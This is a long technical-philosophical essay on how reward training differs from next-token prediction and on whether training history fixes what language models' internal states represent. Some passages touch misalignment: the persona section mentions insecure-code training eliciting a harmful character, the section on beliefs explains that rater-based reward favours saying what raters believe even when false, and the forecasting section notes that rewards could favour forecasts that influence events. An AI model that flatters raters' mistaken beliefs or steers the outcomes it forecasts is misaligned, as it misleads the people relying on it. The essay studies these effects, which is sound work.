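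Cross-entropy training is a policy gradient in which every token gets a reward of 1 and the samples come from the data. *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026) describes cross-entropy training as approximating a fixed external dataset, and reinforcement learning as learning from the model's own generations.

The result of training depends heavily on whether the samples come from the text or from the network. Suppose the network picks the next token itself after the phrase that continues with *all* 70 per cent of the time, and receives a reward of 1 if its pick matches the text. The best policy is to pick *all* every time, just as the improper scoring rule for the rainy town favoured complete certainty. Cross-entropy, however, is lowest when the network gives *all* a probability of 0.7. Both methods reward correct next tokens, but the estimand is the most common token under the matching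 reward and the whole distribution under cross-entropy.

If a match earns 1/π(*a*) instead of 1, the average step is the same as in pretraining, because the π(*a*) from sampling cancels. A match on a token with probability 0.5 then earns 2, and one on a token with probability 0.01 earns 100. An ordinary checker does not give such rewards, because they depend on the network's current probabilities. *Diversity or Precision* also recasts cross-entropy as a single-step policy gradient. Pretraining can therefore be called a form of reinforcement learning, but copying a distribution is still different from finding the best-scoring answer.

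### What a penalty for leaving the base model does

When companies train on human preferences, they usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, write the quantity to be maximised as

E[*r*(*x*)] − β KL(π, π₀)

Here *x* is a whole response, π₀ is the starting model, and β sets the size of the penalty. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(*x*)/π₀(*x*)) over the new model's responses. It is zero if the two models are identical and positive otherwise. The best policy is

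π\*(*x*) = π₀(*x*) exp(*r*(*x*)/β) / *Z*

where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1.

*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof that π\* maximizes the objective. Solving this formula for *r*(*x*) and substituting the result into the objective gives β log *Z* − β KL(π, π\*). The first term is the same for every policy, and the second is highest when π equals π\*.

Suppose the starting model gives three answers the probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and only the last two earn a reward. With β at 0.5, each rewarded answer's probability is multiplied by e², about 7.4, before rescaling.

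| Answer | Starting model | Reward | Best policy, β = 0.5 | Limit as β approaches 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0 | 0.17 | 0 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | 0.21 | 0.25 |

B remains three times as probable as C, because the reward treats them equally and the penalty preserves their original ratio. Without any penalty, every split between B and C has the same expected reward of 1, so the learning algorithm determines the split. A step of the average policy gradient from this starting point raises B's raw score in proportion to 0.18 and C's in proportion to 0.06, so B's lead over C grows.

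Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayesian updating, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. In the example, the update is the same as the one from observing a signal that always accompanies B and C but accompanies A only 13.5 per cent of the time. As the penalty approaches zero, the best policy approaches the starting model's distribution given that the answer earns the reward. This is probably the best way to make "predicting a good text" precise.

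The evidence is unusual, though, because its strength depends on β, which an engineer chooses. With β at 1, the probability of A would be 0.36 instead of 0.17. No fact about the answers makes either figure correct, so although the result has the form of a Bayesian posterior, it isn't an estimate that anyone could later check.

Korbak and colleagues also draw a stronger conclusion, that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. Maximising reward alone concentrates all the probability on the best-scoring responses, and they cite work on translation, summaries and dialogue in which text became less varied or less fluent. They also point to Generative Distributional Control, a method that fits a model to a target distribution, is not equivalent to reinforcement learning, and has comparable results. Their argument is persuasive when people want varied text,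 but for a sum with one correct answer, developers may want the probability concentrated on the best-scoring responses.

The theory describes an optimum that real training may not reach. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), explicit KL penalties often change little compared with stopping training early. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account doesn't explain some experimental regularities, such as reward rising roughly with the square root of the KL divergence. Some developers leave the penalty out when training on problems with checkable answers, as in DAPO, an open recipe from 2025.

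### Predictors inside the training process

Training on human preferences involves a separate network, the reward model, that is a predictor in the strict sense. It gives a score to each response. When people prefer response *w* to response *l*, its loss is

−log σ(*r*<sub>*w*</sub> − *r*<sub>*l*</sub>)

where σ converts the difference in scores to a probability. If the preferred response scores 2 points higher, the reward model has given the person's actual choice a probability of 0.88, and the loss is 0.13. Anyone can compare such probabilities with further choices.

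The reward model's target is usually called "what people want", but it is narrower than that because, as with hospital costs, training can only fit the choices on record. In two studies that Korbak and colleagues cite, the workers who made those choices came mostly from the United States and South-East Asia, and those who compared the same responses agreed with each other only 68 and 72 per cent of the time.

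The assistant's training may also include some ordinary next-token prediction. Dalvi describes an objective with three terms: reward, the KL penalty, and the log-probability of pretraining text. The last term is meant to keep the network from losing what it learned from that text. Dalvi concludes that an LLM is an agent whose actions are tokens, although the last term in his objective directly trains next-token prediction.

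### How much reward training changes

Pretraining provides many more training signals per token than RLVR. A text of 1,000 tokens gives pretraining about 1,000 comparisons with a correct token, while a solution of 1,000 tokens in RLVR is marked right or wrong only once. This suggests that most of what a network contains comes from pretraining. But the number of signals is a poor guide to behaviour, since one bit can be enough to choose between two very different policies that the network could already carry out.

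Calibration gives more direct evidence. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) compared the model's confidence with its accuracy on multiple-choice questions before and after post-training. The average gap rose from 0.007 to 0.074. These results are from an old model, and they don't separate the effect of reward from that of other post-training.

The reward objective can produce such a gap even when the rewards are accurate. Suppose a network can't distinguish between 100 questions, and the answer is B for 70 of them and C for the other 30. A calibrated starting model gives B a probability of 0.7. If each correct answer receives a reward of 1, the best policy under a KL penalty with β = 0.5 raises this probability to 0.84. It no longer estimates how often B is right, although the network may still contain that information.

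Researchers disagree more about whether reward training gives networks new abilities. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave models many attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. Models trained with RLVR did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when given enough attempts.

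A small example shows how both results can hold. Suppose a base model has a 10 per cent chance of solving problem A on each attempt and a 2 per cent chance of solving problem B, and reward training changes these rates to 90 per cent and zero. The average success rate on a single attempt rises from 6 to 45 per cent. But given 256 attempts at each problem, the base model almost always solves both at least once, while the trained model never solves B. This is roughly what the KL formula implies, because it multiplies the probabilities of responses the starting model could already produce.

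A weakness of the test is that it counts lucky guesses as solutions. Guessing by coin flip would "solve" 99.9 per cent of yes-or-no questions within ten attempts. Lucky guesses are much rarer in mathematics, and Yue and colleagues read some of the base models' reasoning to check that it was valid.

Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) found a different pattern in *ProRL*. They trained a small reasoning model for much longer than usual on a wide range of tasks, and the trained model solved some problems that the starting model failed no matter how many attempts it had. Each round of reward training samples from the network as updated by earlier rounds, so a solution that was very improbable at the start can become reachable in stages. Both studies used open models much smaller than the leading assistants of 2026, so they don't show how much those assistants gained from reward.

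In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2026) studied a case where next-token prediction and reward training contribute differently. The task is to say whether a string of bits contains an odd or even number of 1s, and the training text mixes short answers with rarer long ones that include the reasoning. They found that transformers could learn the task when reward training followed next-token prediction, but that next-token prediction alone needed extreme amounts of data or computation. They also proved that, for a simplified linear model, the combination works efficiently if the share of long examples is not exponentially small in the number of bits.

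A simple calculation suggests why. Suppose a network writes a long answer 10 per cent of the time and is always right when it does. Otherwise it guesses with a short answer and is right half the time. Long answers then make up 18 per cent of its correct answers. If developers train it to reproduce only the correct answers and repeat the process, that share rises to 31 per cent, then 47, then 64. The long method was in the original data, but a perfect predictor of that data would have used it only 10 per cent of the time. The change counts as a new ability if "ability" means what the network normally does, but not if it means what the network can do at all.

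### Selecting a character

Anthropic's *The persona selection model* (2026) proposes that a network learns to simulate many kinds of characters in pretraining, and that post-training mainly selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. The experiments on emergent misalignment fit this account well, because training on insecure code seemed to bring out a harmful character the network already contained.

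Bayesian updating shows how a reward for one kind of answer could alter others. Suppose half the advice columns in a corpus come from gentle writers, who always tell a reader to apologise after a quarrel, and half from blunt writers, who do so a fifth of the time. Gentle writers then wrote 83 per cent of the columns that recommend an apology. If reward shifts a model towards those columns, the model will probably also become gentler about bad haircuts, even if its answers about haircuts were never rewarded.

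The account is more about character than skill, and is compatible with reward training also creating new methods of solving problems. Anthropic leaves open how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant character explains. The account also does not make the assistant a predictor in the strict sense, because there is no Assistant outside the system whose words could show its predictions to be wrong. A prediction of what a novelist will write, by contrast, can be checked against the novelist's next book.

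### Rewards for accurate predictions

Some developers use rewards to train predictors, so reward training does not always lead away from prediction. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) had a model state its confidence *q* along with each answer. The reward is

*c* − (*q* − *c*)²

where *c* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has a probability *p* of being correct, the expected reward is highest when *q* = *p*, and it then comes to *p*². The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its probability honestly. In their experiments, ordinary reward training harmed calibration, while this reward improved it without lowering accuracy.

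If the developers replaced the squared error with the logarithmic score, the model would sometimes do better by giving an absurd answer and stating zero confidence in it. With honest confidence, the expected reward for an answer with probability *p* of being right would be *p* + *p* log *p* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*), which is −0.19 for an answer with an even chance of being right and 0 for one that is certainly wrong. The logarithmic score is strictly proper for the confidence, but the model also chooses which answer the confidence is about.

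Forecasts can be checked against real events. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes a model with 14 billion parameters that was trained on prediction-market questions and rewarded according to the outcomes. It matched the accuracy of much larger models and was better calibrated. Because the events in the training questions were already over, no forecast could earn a reward by influencing them. Rewarding a model for live, published forecasts could favour forecasts that influence the events they predict.

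Other projects apply reward to next-token prediction itself. *BOW* (2025) trains a model to reason before it predicts the next word, on the grounds that the standard objective teaches what comes next more than why. In RLP, short for reinforcement learning pretraining, a network writes a short piece of reasoning before it predicts a token of ordinary text. Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, reward the reasoning by how much it helps:

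*r* = log *p*(next token | text, reasoning) − log *p̄*(next token | text)

The second probability, *p̄*, comes from a slowly updated copy of the network that doesn't see the reasoning. In an example from NVIDIA's *RLP*, the text is about how plants make food, the reasoning includes the fact that this takes energy from the sun, and the next token is "sunlight". If the reasoning raises the probability of "sunlight" from 0.3 to 0.6, the reward is log 2, or about 0.69. The average reward over the data equals the reduction in cross-entropy.

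Updates apply only to the reasoning tokens, and the objective has no standard next-token loss. Hatamizadeh and colleagues tested the method on a small base model, Qwen3-1.7B, and compared it with more ordinary pretraining on the same text. They then gave every version the same post-training.

| Model | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 30.3 | 39.3 |
| More ordinary pretraining | 30.9 | 39.9 |
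| RLP | **36.0** | **42.5** |

*Average scores on mathematics and science tests, in per cent.*

RLP also raised the average score of a larger model, Nemotron-Nano-12B-v2, from 42.8 to 61.3 per cent, but its score on one set of competition problems fell from 70.6 to 57.2.

An earlier method, RPT, gives a reward only when the predicted token matches the text. This favours predicting the most common token, while RLP's logarithmic reward favours accurate probabilities. In RLP, the same network is both predictor and agent. Training selects its reasoning for the effect on the next prediction, as it would select an agent's actions. The prediction estimates a token already in the text, which the reasoning cannot change.

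### A causal test for agents

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) treats a system as an agent if it would adapt its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock blocking a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same shape if the pipe were wider.

"Discovering Agents" illustrates the test with a mouse between two squares. Cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left, and the mouse slips on ice and goes the wrong way a quarter of the time. Setting off to the right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 0.7. If someone makes the ice so slippery that the mouse goes the wrong way three-quarters of the time, setting off to the left gives the same 0.7. A mouse that learns about the change and switches to the left passes the test.

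A formal version uses two further experiments. The first tests whether the mouse cares about its position for its own sake. A researcher makes the cheese independent of position, and if the mouse then stops adapting to the ice, position mattered only as a way to get cheese. The second tests whether the mouse's choices respond to their consequences at all. The researcher makes the choices ineffective and checks that further changes to the cheese no longer alter them. Kenton and colleagues' algorithm uses such experiments to identify which variables are decisions and which are goals, assuming, among other things, that the agents choose optimally.

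The answer depends on what counts as part of the system. If someone rewired a heater so that it cooled the room, an existing thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold. But designers who knew about the rewiring would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with its design process passes the test. Kenton and colleagues draw the same distinction in reinforcement learning. The training process counts as an agent, but the learned policy generally doesn't, because it stays fixed when the effects of its actions change. The CoinRun agents that ran past the moved coin are an example of a fixed policy.

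Imagine that a sprinkler comes on outside each time a base model outputs the word "rain" during pretraining. Rewiring the sprinkler would not change the text, the loss or the trained network. So the base model is not an agent with respect to the sprinkler, even when we include its training.

The test is less decisive than it looks, because a network's outputs affect its loss, and a different loss function would have produced a different network. If the loss counts as part of the world, pretraining passes the test with low loss as its goal, and so does the training of a weather network. It is therefore more useful to compare which effects of an output can change the score. In pretraining, an output changes the score only through how close it is to a token that is already fixed. In reward training, an output can also change the score by changing what comes next, such as whether a program runs.

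A reward-trained model passes the test only if its training process is counted as part of the system. If the checker had accepted only solutions with a proof, training would have favoured different responses. But once training has ended, secretly changing the checker does not change how the network responds.

Unlike a thermostat, a language model can be told in its input that the effects of its actions have changed. Suppose the instructions state that the red button opens a door and the blue one sounds an alarm, and the model chooses red to let someone out. If an operator swaps the two descriptions and the model then chooses blue, it has adapted to the change without any change to its weights. A base model might do the same when continuing a story, because a sensible character would. The test can therefore show that the behaviour is an agent's, but not whether the network selects actions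 for their effects or predicts a character who does.

Adaptation is easier to see when an assistant is deployed with tools, because the results of its earlier actions become part of the text. If a search command stops working, the error message appears in the input, and a capable assistant tries another command. The network, tools and results together can therefore pass the test while the network's parameters stay fixed. They may still fail if a change leaves no trace in the text, as when a "save" command reports success but deletes the file.

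*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) offers a rival account that does not depend on how a system came about. A POMDP is a decision problem in which the decision-maker can observe only part of the situation. On this account, a machine is an agent if someone can consistently interpret its internal states as beliefs about such a problem and its behaviour as a solution. A frozen network could therefore count as an agent regardless of its training. But someone can interpret even a machine with no outputs as taking actions, and those actions would exist only in the interpretation.

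## Language models' internal states: whether training history fixes their content

If agency depends only on how someone can interpret a machine, a frozen network's training makes no difference to whether it is an agent. Many philosophers give history a much larger role in determining what an internal state is about. According to teleosemantics, a state represents whatever evolution or learning selected it to track. If this holds for language models, the loss and the data help determine what a pattern of activations means, and two networks with the same parameters could represent different things if they were trained differently.

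### How a state can be wrong

A theory of what states represent (their content) has to leave room for mistakes. Suppose a brain state represents whatever causes it. Cats usually cause a certain state in Ana, but one evening some crumpled paper causes it too. On this theory the state represents "cats or crumpled paper", so Ana made no mistake about the paper. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* uses much the same example to show that the simple causal theory fails because it turns every possible mistake into part of the content.

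Teleosemantics solves this problem with functions. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise. Its function is to pump because pumping, not thumping, kept our ancestors alive, and a diseased heart that can't pump still has that function. Likewise, if learning kept Ana's state because it tracked cats, the state's function is to track cats, and it fails to perform that function when paper sets it off.

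According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some teleosemantic theories count conditioning and other kinds of learning as selection, in addition to selection over generations. Gradient descent is a reasonable candidate for this kind of selection because it keeps what lowers the loss, although it has no population of rival networks.

### Flies and pellets

A frog snaps at anything small, dark and moving. In a pond such things are mostly flies, but the frog will also snap at a pellet thrown past it. Snapping at the pellet is a mistake if the frog's visual state means "fly", but not if it means "small, dark, moving thing". The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that natural selection cannot determine which content the state has when flies and small, dark, moving things always occur together.

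The usual reply is that selection depends on causes. A heart's thumping always goes with its pumping, but only the pumping explains why animals have hearts. In the frog's case, though, both features had an effect, because frogs found food by responding to small, dark, moving things, and the food kept them alive.

Ruth Millikan works out what a frog's internal state represents from the systems that use it. The tongue strike fed frogs only when there was food in front of them, so on her view the state represents frog food, and snapping at an inedible pellet is a mistake. Karen Neander looks instead at the system that produces the state. A frog's eyes cannot detect nutrition, so evolution cannot have selected frogs for detecting it. On her view the state represents something small, dark and moving, so snapping at the pellet is not a mistake, though snapping at a large, looming hand would be.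 *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* counts this indeterminacy about what the state represents among the most important objections that such theories have not satisfactorily answered.

A related problem is that the frog's state also tracks the light travelling from the fly to its eye. Neander answers that frogs responded to the light as a means of responding to the fly, not the other way round. Text stands between a language model and the world much as light stands between the frog and the fly, but the model seems to track the world as a means of predicting text. If a base model has a state that tracks a fact about Poland, training kept that state because the fact helped to predict text.

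### A state that varies with truth

Researchers might find a direction in a language model's activations along which true sentences, such as "Warsaw is the capital of Poland", score high and false ones, such as "Kraków is the capital of Poland", score low. This internal state would probably also vary with how often people write such sentences, whether most people believe them, and whether the people who rate the model's answers would approve of them. The state could represent any of these.

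In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) ask how the vectors inside a text-trained network could be about anything outside language. They adapt an older puzzle by Stevan Harnad about a learner who has only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where looking up a symbol leads only to more symbols. The published version (2026) sets two conditions for a state to be about something in the world. It must carry information about that thing through suitable causal links, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information.

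Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that text meets the first condition because people who live in the world wrote it. Its links to the world are indirect, but people also learn about quarks and ancient cities indirectly, through books and instruments. For the second condition, they rely mainly on fine-tuning for factual accuracy. If the imagined state helps a model give true answers, and training keeps it for that reason, its function is to track the facts.

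They are more tentative about text prediction alone. It may be enough in domains with strict rules, such as board games, where tracking the board helps predict the next move, as in Othello-GPT. General text is harder because it contains fiction, lies and popular mistakes, and the loss rewards predicting those too.

They think adding cameras or a body would not settle the matter. They imagine a brain implant that records everything a person sees, hears and does, and a network that learns to predict the next few seconds of these recordings. This network would connect words with sights and movements in great detail. But like a language model, it would still learn from records of other people's contact with the world, so it would also need the right history of selection.

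Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, distinguishes more sharply between the two stages of training. Pretraining stabilises a tendency to produce probable continuations, and the loss favours the most probable one even if it is false. When people rate answers for honesty, however, training can weaken a tendency to give false answers, and it does so because the answers are false.

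In Williams's example, Poland moves its capital to Kraków, but the news has not spread and most people still write "Warsaw". A base model that continues "the capital city of Poland is" with "Warsaw" has succeeded at its task, because "Warsaw" is still the most likely next word. A model fine-tuned to give true answers has failed at its task if it gives the same output.

However, the task of the whole system does not settle what each of its internal states represents. A base model continuing an essay by someone with poor knowledge of geography might first work out the correct capitals and then adjust its answer towards a likely error. Williams also allows that the model might use only the statistics of which city names follow which country names.

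### Facts or beliefs

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, applies teleosemantics more strictly and concludes that the activations of pretrained models represent co-occurrence statistics, and that fine-tuning redirects them towards the beliefs people express in text and in their annotations of outputs. On this view, the imagined state would never represent truth itself, though after fine-tuning it would represent what people take to be true.

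Suppose raters judge 100 statements and are mistaken about five of them. An internal state that followed the facts would earn their approval 95 times, while one that followed their beliefs would earn it 100 times. Training therefore favours following the raters' beliefs when these differ from the facts. A false sentence that raters believe earns as much reward as a true one. The frog's history was different because pellets never fed frogs, so food mattered to the frog's selection even though its eyes couldn't detect nutrition.

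The comparison favours the belief reading for training on human approval. Williams, Coelho Mollo and Millière could answer that raters' beliefs are mostly true because people have checked them against the world, so the facts are among the causes of the reward. If the reward comes instead from a program that multiplies 17 by 24 and accepts only 408, it depends on the correct product, whatever anyone believes.

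The paper adds that a system can be competent about the world, at least where understanding is concerned, without having states directed at the world. If so, good answers about Poland would not show which reading is correct.

### Whether selection on text is enough

Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, argues that no training of this kind connects a model's states to the world. Frogs evolved under pressure to eat flies and escape predators, in direct contact with both. Training, by contrast, selects a language model for producing suitable language. The people who rate its outputs know the world, but they pass on only their judgements about text, so the model's standards come from them.

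Cojocariu illustrates the point with settlers who take an Earth-trained model to Mars. Their own use of "outside" soon changes, because outside is now deadly, but the model still suggests stepping out for fresh air. This is good evidence that the model's states follow text and not its surroundings, but weaker evidence that they have no content, because a state must have content to be out of date. On Millikan's view, for example, a frog that keeps snapping in a laboratory where only pellets fly past misrepresents the pellets as food.

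A language model gets its standards of correctness from its trainers, but this is not a decisive problem either. A customs dog learns to sit when it smells a drug because a handler rewards it. The dog's internal state can have the function of tracking the drug even though the dog knows nothing of the law behind the reward. But the dog smells the drug itself, while a language model receives only text about drugs. Cojocariu makes a similar contrast with the frog, whose state stops when the fly goes away.

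*Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) treats links to things through other people's words as no different from many of our own. A historian, for example, can discuss Carthage without having seen it. Cojocariu's answer depends on a further claim, which teleosemantics alone does not require, that words refer only when they connect with experiences a person has already had. Someone who accepts that claim will deny that text-only training can ground content, whatever its objective.

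### Content from matching structure

A rival approach starts with structure instead of history. Internal states correspond to a set of things if relations among the states preserve relations among the things. For example, Abdou and colleagues found in 2021 that similarities among language models' activations for colour words modestly matched similarities among the colours. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) uses structural theories, and theories based on the information that states carry, to argue that language models' activations refer to things and have truth conditions.

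Correspondences are easy to find, though, just as one street plan fits every town with the same grid. Williams imagines that distances between states of a frog's brain happen to match distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy, but nobody would conclude from this that the frog represents the asteroids.

Williams therefore requires that the system exploit the correspondence. Its processing must respond to the internal relation, and its success must depend on how well that relation matches the thing represented. Merullo and colleagues provide some evidence for the first condition. They found a vector that certain layers add when a model turns "Poland" into "Warsaw". Adding the same vector while the model processed other countries often moved its output towards their capitals, but had no effect in 37 per cent of cases.

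The second requirement is harder to test, because facts about capitals and statistics about city names largely agree, though they can differ where a famous city is not the capital, as with Sydney in Australia. Williams proposes adjusting the activations to match the facts more closely, then the statistics, and comparing the effects on performance. Chen and colleagues did part of this in 2023. When they pushed a model's activations for a city away from the city's true coordinates, the model became worse at naming the city's country. They did not test word statistics for comparison.

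They also scored the answers against the facts, although their models had only been pretrained. Williams argues that the right measure for such models is whether an answer is probable. This measure comes from the training history, so his structural account also depends on history.

### Two networks with identical weights

Suppose two companies fine-tune copies of one base model on the same geography questions. Company A's raters check the answers against the real world. Company B is making a computer game set in a fictional Europe, and its raters check the answers against the game's script. The script agrees with reality on every question in the training set, so the two groups give identical ratings. If the companies also use the same training settings and random numbers, the two networks end up with identical weights.

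Poland then moves its capital to Kraków, while Warsaw remains the capital in the game. Both networks still output "Warsaw". If training history fixes the standard, A's output is now wrong and B's is still right.

| Approach | Imagined state after pretraining | After fine-tuning for accuracy | Could A and B differ? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coelho Mollo and Millière | Perhaps facts, in some domains | Facts | Yes |
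| Williams | Facts or word statistics, depending on which the network exploits | The same options, tested by true answers | Yes |
| *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* | Co-occurrence statistics | Human beliefs | Yes |
| Cojocariu | Patterns in text, not grounded in the world | The same | No |
| Correspondence alone | Anything with a matching structure | The same | No |

*What each approach implies about the imagined state, and about the two networks.*

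The philosophical ancestor of this test is Swampman, a perfect replica of the philosopher Donald Davidson that forms by accident from colliding particles. He would talk exactly as Davidson did, but he has no history of selection, so teleosemantics implies that he has no beliefs at all. Many people find this absurd. Fred Dretske replied with a replica of his old car, which a storm assembles in a junkyard. Its fuel needle doesn't move, but it would be a mistake to call the gauge broken, because nobody designed it to do anything. (Ordinary copies of a network are different, since they exist because of the original's training and can inherit its functions.)

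Another objection is that identical networks give the same outputs in the same conditions, so a difference in content explains nothing about their behaviour. Fodor argued that science should classify states by their causal powers. But biologists still call a failed kidney a kidney, although it has lost the relevant powers, because they want to say what has gone wrong. An engineer can predict the two networks' answers from the weights alone, but needs a standard from outside the weights to say which answers are errors.

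That standard could also come from a modeller's use of the network instead of its training. If company A sold its network to the game's makers, they would count "Warsaw" as correct, and their use would determine what the network represents. Ruyant gives the makers of language models a similar role in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, arguing that the models represent a class of appropriate text that their makers construct.

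### What the objective contributes

Selection accounts tie content to training more directly than the other approaches do, but they don't make content depend on what the objective is called. Rewarding a network by 1/π(*a*) when its sampled token *a* matches the text, where π(*a*) is the probability it gave that token, produces the same average training step as cross-entropy. Two developers using these methods with exact averages could arrive at the same weights, one by "reinforcement learning" and the other by "prediction". On a selection account, the states would also have the same content, because in both cases training kept them for helping to match the text.

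The CoinRun agents show that a model's internal states may not represent what its training objective rewards. Only reaching the coin earned a reward, but the critic's value estimates were high near the end wall whether or not a coin was there. Millikan's approach suggests that the state behind these estimates represents the coin, since reaching the wall led to a reward only because the coin was beside it. The state is therefore inaccurate when the coin has moved. Neander's approach suggests that the state represents the wall, because training cannot have selected a sensitivity to the coin that the network never had.

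Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in 2 per cent of the training levels. The reward stayed the same, but the change gave an advantage to networks that could tell the coin from the wall. If a state in such a network responds to the coin, and training kept the state because it does, Millikan's and Neander's approaches both imply that the state represents the coin.
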